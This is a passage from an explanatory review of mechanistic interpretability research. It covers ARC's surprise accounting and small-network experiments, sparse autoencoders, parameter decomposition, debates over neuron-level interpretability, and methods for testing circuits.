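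The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that helped fund this work, concluded from it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof would have to account for every way in which parts of the network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Proving that a pattern is absent is generally hard. For example, people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, not because they have a proof but because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured.

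### Explanations that can be wrong

ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on the structure found so far and assumes that everything else is unrelated. If someone later finds more structure, the guess changes.

Researchers already use heuristic explanations when they study circuits. In an image classifier, the weights that connect an early curve detector to a later one seem to explain why the later neuron responds to curves. To prove this, researchers would have to rule out another neuron that responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. Instead, they assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

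When ARC applied the approach to a transformer that picks the largest number, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but they came without a guarantee. Heuristic explanations rely on the assumption that structure such as a deliberately hidden backdoor is absent. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching for structure thoroughly, so an explanation's value for safety depends on how good the search was.

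### Counting surprise in bits

Without a proof, some other measure has to take the place of length and tightness. ARC's is called surprise accounting, and it uses the standard unit of information. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. ARC then adds two amounts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

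The first amount grows each time the explanation relies on something that could have been otherwise, such as a weight being positive. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. The second amount is large for a vague explanation, and the first is large for one that lists every case.

ARC gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but its output is always TRUE.

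| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, the output for each of the $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs is like a coin flip between TRUE and FALSE, so learning that all of them are TRUE takes 256 bits of information.

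The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so it takes 1 bit to specify that it is an OR. An OR outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which lowers the remaining surprise to $256 \log_2(4/3)$, or 106.25 bits. This removes more than half the surprise but is far from proving that the output is always TRUE.

Next, someone might compare the NOT gates in the two halves. At the eight places nearest the inputs, one half has a NOT and the other doesn't, while at the other seven places the halves match. Checking these 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The comparison suggests that the two halves tend to disagree slightly, which raises the chance that at least one of them is TRUE from 75 to about 78 percent. The total hardly changes.

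Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating this takes another 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs. We can now see that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the output must be TRUE as well, and no surprise remains.

### When to stop looking

To judge whether a better explanation is likely to exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, both measured in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

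ARC knows how much optimisation went into the circuit, because one of its researchers built it. The researcher chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its opposite and joined them with an OR. That fixed 23 two-way choices (seven gates, 15 places for a NOT, and the final gate), which matches the 23 bits of total surprise.

Training selects a network's weights from all the possible settings. If only one random setting in $2^{40}$ performed as well as the trained network, training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation. ARC defines a full understanding as one whose total surprise is no larger than the amount of optimisation. This limits how simple an explanation has to be. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a table of those facts can count as a full understanding, as long as nothing shorter accounts for them. Lillicrap and Kording point out that facts about balloons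 can't be compressed. That would not prevent full understanding in this sense, although a person still couldn't hold the table in mind.

One objection is that the number of bits depends on an arbitrary reference class, meaning the set of alternatives that could have occurred instead. Noticing the OR counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely. If the designer was equally likely to use any of the 16 possible two-input gates, it counts as 4 bits. A trained network has no designer who can say what the alternatives were. The distribution of random starting weights is a natural reference class, but a different distribution would give a different number of bits. Nobody can directly count how many settings of a large network's weights would perform as well, either.

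The objection matters less for comparing two explanations of the same network using the same alternatives. It matters more for claiming that an explanation is complete, because that requires two totals to match, and both depend on the choice of alternatives. ARC can cap the amount of optimisation at the number of bits needed to store the weights, but the real figure could be much lower.

### A network with ten parameters

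In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks for testing these ideas. Each has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and was trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These are recurrent neural networks, which read the list one number at a time and keep a short list of activations, the hidden state $h$, as a memory. After the last number, they turn the hidden state into a score for each position:

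$$h_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ W^{hi} x + W^{hh} h_{\text{old}}\right), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh} h_{\text{final}}$$

Here $x$ is the number the network is reading, the $W$s are grids of weights, and the hidden state starts at zero. ReLU is the step that replaces negative totals with zero.

The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has ten parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000 tries. ARC's analysis also produced a version with weights set by hand that is always right:

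$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the list is 5, 2. After the 5, the neurons hold 5 and 0. After the 2, the first neuron's total is −5 + 0 + 2 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The second neuron's total is 5 − 0 − 2 = 3. The scores are −3 for the first position and 3 for the second, which is correct. In general, after both numbers, one neuron holds how much the second number exceeds the first, and the other holds how much the first exceeds the second.

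The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but the values are less tidy. The difference between its two scores is $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the input plane the input is in. In four regions, the answer is always right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions contain inputs where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal, so $a_0$ and $a_1$ have to be almost equal too. They agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, which implies an error rate of one in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or about one in 13,000.

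The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of the four easy regions;
- about 22 bits for the close agreement in the other two, at 11 bits each.

That makes about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC says this "plausibly matches" the optimisation that training supplied, since training probably had to make $a_0$ and $a_1$ almost equal. This is reasonable, but nobody counted the bits of optimisation. At 32 bits per weight, the upper limit is 320 bits, so even here the claim of full understanding relies partly on judgement.

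### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC explained the ten-parameter network by checking every region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth and with the length of the list it takes as input. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the ten-parameter one. The analysis let its researchers set weights by hand that are right 99.99 percent of the time.

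The next network ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for meaningful features, as most interpretability researchers would.

It found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network, and that their values add up to the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. On the list 3, 5, 2, the pair holds (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0), which add up to 3, 5 and 5.

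Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number falls short of the largest. Neurons 6 and 1 hold roughly the same value, but neuron 6 leaves out the number before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. This helps with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC extended the idea to a network with hand-set weights, which computes all ten "leave-one-out" maximums and reaches 99 percent accuracy.

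However, that network needs 22 hidden neurons, and the trained one has only 16. Most of the 11 neurons ARC had not explained are densely connected to one another, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own version. Its descriptions of the five explained neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. ARC calls the explanation incomplete because ARC could not use it to calculate the network's accuracy.

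Since ARC published the problem, others have found more structure in the network. They can approximate several neurons' activations from the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, and they have described how the final hidden state encodes positions. But they found much of this by watching the network run on examples. ARC wants someone to deduce the structure from the weights and use it to estimate the network's accuracy, which no published solution does yet.

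### Competing with random samples

Anyone can estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy without understanding it, by running it on random lists and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is $p$, the estimate's average squared error after $N$ runs is $p(1-p)/N$. For this network, 10,000 runs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy.

ARC's standard is that a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from the network's structure, should have an average squared error no larger than that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of calculations were as accurate as tens of thousands of samples. For the 32-parameter network, ARC roughly matched sampling. For the 432-parameter network, it would consider a match a major research breakthrough. Because a single estimate could be accurate by luck,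 ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered versions of the network.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* turns this standard into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be a method that takes the weights and a short explanation, and estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights. An explanation of that length could still contain the answer, so ARC requires the method to handle many related questions, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

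ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that a method may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes inputs of $n$ bits, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A person would guess that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic method would count only those hundred outputs as 1, keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, and estimate an average of $100/2^n$. To justify a higher estimate, it would need an explanation of why the network would output 1 on other inputs too.

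The conjecture is bold because, if true, it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It also changes what understanding means, because the explanation could be as large as the network and no easier to read. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". A method that passed this test could be very useful for prediction and still leave people unable to say how the network works.

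### Progress on networks that have learned nothing

ARC's main published success in 2026 concerns networks with random weights, before any training. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of such a network over random inputs that follow a bell curve. They never run an input through it. They begin with a statistical description of all the inputs and work out how each layer changes it:

1. The description consists of cumulants, which are statistics such as the mean of each activation, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order versions for larger groups.
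2. When a layer multiplies activations by weights, exact rules give the new cumulants.
3. When a neuron applies its non-linear function, the method approximates the function with a polynomial and works out roughly how the cumulants change.
4. At the last layer, the estimated mean is the answer.

The method works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so its total nearly follows a bell curve, and the first few cumulants describe it well. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling needs more computation than the method, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four.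 With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probability of rare outputs well.

ARC then set up a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to find better methods for random networks, and encouraged contestants to use language models. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a post on the contest's forum, compares a sampling-free method with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The method's advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper and grew as they got wider. At a width of 256, its squared error was 2 percent of sampling's with four layers, 11 percent with eight and about the same as sampling's with 32. At a width of 1,024 with 32 layers, its squared error was about a third of sampling's.

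Another entry shows that beating random sampling doesn't always require understanding the network. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs, the same for every network, and a faster way to multiply matrices. It scored 4.2 times better than the contest's random-sampling reference. The contest allows this because ARC wants the best method of any kind, though ARC expects the best possible one to be mechanistic.

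ARC has also reported fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving averages of random products. Trained networks remain harder because training gives the weights structure that a method for random weights doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for networks at the start of training. When ARC announced the contest, it said that good estimates for trained networks were still challenging "even for tiny models".

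*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and using it in an estimate. It adds that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag". ARC plans to watch a network throughout training and record structure as it forms, partly because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this well, studying the finished network might never be enough.

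### What the 432-parameter network implies for large models

ARC argues that fully understanding its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This is convincing as a point about methods, since a method that could account for everything in a network with billions of parameters should also be able to account for everything in one with 432. No current method can, so existing techniques don't justify a claim to fully understand a large model in ARC's sense.

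Networks may not get steadily harder to explain as they grow. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had about 8,300 parameters each, and two sentences describe their mechanism quite well. The recurrent network that ARC could not fully explain has about a twentieth as many. One likely reason it is harder to explain is that a transformer can look back at all the numbers at once, whereas the recurrent network has to store everything it will need later in 16 activations. It uses fewer neurons than ARC's own version needed, which may be why its neurons are so hard to separate. A larger network might have room to keep its computations apart, but if superposition is common, large networks are short of room too.

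The failure also isn't evidence that a full explanation is impossible. ARC thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, so the 432-parameter network has had far less attention than language models. A better method, or an AI system good at this kind of mathematics, might succeed.

Many uses of an explanation don't require anything this strict. Someone who wanted to interfere with the network's record of the largest number would already know to start with neurons 2 and 4. But the network gets 4.7 percent of lists wrong, and nobody can calculate that figure from what they know about its neurons. Sampling gives the figure easily here, because mistakes are common and anyone can generate more lists. Sampling would help much less with a large model whose most serious failures were rare or happened only in situations nobody had thought to test.

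## Which parts of a network can be understood one at a time

ARC got stuck on its 432-parameter network when it reached neurons that feed into one another so densely that studying any one of them alone reveals little. Anyone who hopes to explain a large model from the bottom up needs parts that make sense separately. There are three main candidates:

| Part | What goes in | What the method optimises | What comes out |
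|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Text, which the model processes as usual | Nothing | The texts that activate each neuron, and the vector it adds to the residual stream |
| Dictionary features, from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) | One layer's activations on a lot of text | Rebuilding the activations from as few dictionary entries as possible | A dictionary of directions, and the few that are active on each token |
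| Pieces of the weights, from parameter decomposition | The weights, and text | Keeping the output the same while removing as many pieces as possible | Simple pieces that add up to the weights, and the few that each token needs |

### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Researchers tried neurons first because they didn't have to search for them. In 2023 an OpenAI project had a language model describe what activates each neuron in another model, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. The same year, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

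Superposition seemed to explain these results, so many researchers turned to SAEs. An SAE takes a vector of activations $x$ and approximates it as

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is active. Training makes the approximation as close as it can while keeping almost every $f_i$ at zero. From a layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues got more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater found them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

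The approximation always leaves something out, and the dictionary's contents depend on its size. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that a larger dictionary can replace one broad feature with several narrower ones. In the extreme, it could memorise the text by having a separate entry for every training example. So we can't infer how many features the network uses from the number in a dictionary.

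### Interpretable features in random networks

A feature that people can describe might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers, then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they gave a language model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

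In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

One possible reason is that text has structure of its own, and a random network may preserve much of it. If "Tuesday" always enters the network as the same vector, later layers will contain some trace of it, and an SAE can find a "Tuesday" feature that is easy to describe. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. This suggests that SAEs do find things the networks learned in training, but that the usual scores barely reflect this. The scores separated trained from random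 networks better when the models were small.

The same problem could affect any method that judges a part by how easily someone can describe what activates it. It helps to also remove the part and see whether the model's predictions get worse. A random network can't do well on this test by accident, because its predictions are already useless.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition includes removal in its search for parts, and it looks for those parts in the weights instead of the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms directly in the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

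The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It splits a network into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributed to the output and runs the network with only the top few. Training adjusts the components so that those few reproduce the output and each one is simple. But each component is a full set of weights, so a hundred of them take a hundred times the network's memory. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced the memory needed by using much smaller pieces. They also trained a second network to predict which pieces each input needs, and checked its predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

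The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, works on a complete language model, although a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. It writes each grid of weights $W$ in those layers as

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^{\top}$ measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction $v_c$, and writes that amount in the direction $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small. For each token, the second network gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$, which can be anything from $g_c$ to 1, and runs the model with the altered weights. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can be shrunk or removed, which should hardly change the output.

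There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method picks some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. Training penalises any change in the output. It also penalises relying on many pieces at once, using the same piece on many tokens, and leaving a lot in $\Delta$.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why they test so many combinations. Suppose someone invented a separate piece for each training example, and each piece gave the right output for its own example and counted as unimportant for all others. Running only the important piece would reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the pieces would just be a lookup table. Switching some of the "unimportant" pieces back on would ruin the output and reveal the problem.

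The method could use up to 38,912 pieces for the small language model, but it used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 on any one token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times that size, the number of pieces used stayed about the same. In the same test, transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes, used nearly all the pieces they were allowed.

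Many of the pieces are easy to describe, including some in attention layers, which have no neurons to study. One pair directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect on it. Researchers who studied each head separately would have seen only part of this mechanism.

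Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. They say they picked an easy case.

The pieces don't fully account for even this small model. With only the important pieces running, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to remove unimportant pieces. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so some pieces that look unimportant matter a lot in certain combinations.

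They aren't sure how much of this damage a good decomposition should withstand. A thorough search for damage can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that really are idle, much as worst-case errors added up in the proofs by Gross and colleagues. Requiring complete robustness could therefore rule out explanations that are right in almost every case anyone cares about.

### The return to neurons

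In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be positive or negative. The neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore change the stream in opposite directions. The two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can have different functions.

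The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more functions if weak activations count. When Cammarata counted only strong activations, he found that closer to 97 percent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, although the samples were small. Tools can also make mistakes. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier words.

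The 1.7 and 90 percent figures come from different models and tools and measure different things, so the rise doesn't show how much neurons themselves have changed. The OpenAI project tested whether a description could predict a neuron's activations, whereas Cammarata asks whether the things that activate a neuron belong together.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, come closer to the older test. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They had AI agents describe neurons and then tested the descriptions:

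- A model that read a description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95 percent accuracy, compared with random text.
- When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired after removing the neuron.
- A model could use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

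The second result is the most useful, because it tests whether the description captures what the neuron does that the model depends on. The first is easier to achieve, since random text is often about something else. Telling a passage about the Titanic from one about another shipwreck would be harder.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations on each run, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that researchers can mostly concentrate on strong activations, which are also the ones that descriptions predict best. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92 percent of its neurons. And because the 2.9 percent is an average, weak activations could still matter in rare cases. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have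 several unrelated jobs.

### Whether superposition was the right explanation

Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier in *Zoom In*. The best-known evidence was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found it, thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says no later neuron does, and knows of no other published example.

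Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one has several for different kinds of car. The smaller networks' neurons didn't mix more unrelated things together, although they should have if networks use superposition when they have too few neurons to represent each thing separately.

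Some neurons still look like mixtures of features, and Cammarata thinks most of them became that way during training. One first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of the Gospel of John. The two have almost nothing in common except the word "John", which the neuron promotes in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

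They also tested two other reasons for avoiding neurons. One was that the same concept seems to have a different representation in each layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. This was true, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still make sense of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) goes on to use neurons to steer models.

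Superposition does occur in small artificial networks when each feature appears only rarely. Some overlap in the residual stream is also unavoidable. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart has 12,288 neurons, which all write to a vector with 768 entries, so their outputs can't all be kept separate. But neurons are still useful parts as long as each one mostly does related things, even if their outputs overlap later.

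### Larger models and stranger text

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons they needed went up:

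| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if each of those neurons is easy to understand, describing all 286,000 at 15 words each would take more than four million words for a single token.

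Goodfire's 92 percent figure also excludes an expert that is always on. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 8. Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that their neurons are consistently less polysemantic than those of ordinary models. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of this difference came from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the neurons, but it hasn't yet checked the model Goodfire used. This matters less for Cammarata's 90 percent figure, because Qwen3-32B is not a mixture-of-experts model.

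A description can also be right about familiar text and wrong about something unusual. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and glitch tokens, which make models behave strangely. A description should also predict more than someone could guess from reading the prompt. These requests are reasonable because people most need an explanation where a model might do something unexpected. Goodfire's descriptions helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the collection, so they aren't just summaries of known examples. But a neuron could still respond to something its description doesn't mention.

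### Why understandable parts don't yet explain the whole

Some behaviours need only a few parts of a network. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help the model predict the word "an". The prediction hardly changed when the researchers removed every neuron in the same six layers except these six and four that are always on, but it changed a lot when they removed the six. The rest of the model was still running, though, so the ten neurons don't explain the whole prediction.

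Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their small model closes the bracket in "< u , v >". They found 14 pieces that predict the ">" correctly when every other piece is off. But when they switched other pieces back on in the most damaging combinations, the prediction failed completely. They also studied how the model predicts ">" earlier, right after the "u", and needed 162 pieces for an explanation that still worked under such combinations.

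Their diagrams show how strongly each piece influences the others, but nobody could calculate the model's output from one without also knowing how the pieces combine. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative total with zero. Two inputs of 0.6 would each have no effect alone, but together they would activate the neuron. Someone who studied each input separately would conclude that neither matters. Early results suggest that the pieces may combine more simply than they could have, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence.

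Descriptions of neurons have the same limitation. Someone who knows that a neuron promotes "John" still can't predict whether the model will write "John", because many other neurons promote or suppress it, and attention determines what information reaches them. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues could not tell from the number of rules that applied to a sum whether the model would get it right.

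## How much of the computation current explanations capture

A complete explanation of a model could replace the model and produce the same outputs. Nobody has such an explanation of a language model, but researchers can replace part of a model with a partial explanation, or remove everything the explanation leaves out, and measure how much worse the model performs.

### Replacing activations with a dictionary's version

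The simplest test of an SAE is to replace the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's approximation and run the later layers on it. If the approximation keeps everything important, the model's loss should stay the same. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries. The usual score is

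$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the SAE's approximation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. The SAE scored 98.2 percent, which sounds nearly complete. But setting a layer to zero does so much damage that almost any approximation looks good by comparison. If the loss were normally 2 and rose to 12 with zeros, an SAE that raised it to 2.2 would score 98 percent.

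Gao and colleagues therefore also worked out how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much compute.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more recent figures for nine open models. Standard SAEs raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.24. A rise of 0.08 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 8 percent less probability. A few activations that are far larger than the rest caused part of this increase. Removing the strongest direction before the SAE and adding it back afterwards cut the added loss in Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.115 to 0.065, the lowest of the nine. In the other models, it cut the added loss by about 11 percent at most.

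The worst result was for Pythia-6.9B, whose loss rose to 3.20 with a standard SAE. That is about the same as the 3.19 loss of Pythia-1.4B without an SAE, even though Pythia-1.4B is about a fifth of the size and was trained on the same text.

### What the leftover error contains

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly, and the error changes with every token. The error may include rare features that a larger dictionary would have found, structure that no sum of a few directions can capture, or noise. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations became predictably more accurate as they grew, but the formula for this trend fitted better when it included some error that remains however large the SAE is. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

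The loss is also an average, so a small rise could hide a large error on a few unusual tokens.

These tests also overstate how much current explanations capture, because they use the SAE's exact numbers rather than people's descriptions of what those numbers mean. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responds to every "stop" is too broad, but it scored high on an earlier test. Someone who relied on that explanation would expect the feature to be active in many places where it isn't.

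### How to test a circuit

A circuit is an explanation of one behaviour, so researchers can test it by removing components. They use two tests:

1. For sufficiency, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the model still does the task.
2. For necessity, they restore the rest of the model, ablate only the circuit, and check that the model now fails.

The results depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose the task is closing quotation marks in computer code. If researchers replace each activation outside the circuit with its average over prompts for this task, the averages still carry the information that the text is code and that a quotation is open, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Averages over all kinds of text carry less of this information, which makes the test harder.

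In a well-known 2022 study, Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit, which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that the circuit contains over two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and that the explanation does not cover the MLP layers.

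Ablation can show that a head matters, but not that it does what the explanation says. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2022, called causal scrubbing. In simplified form, it works like this:

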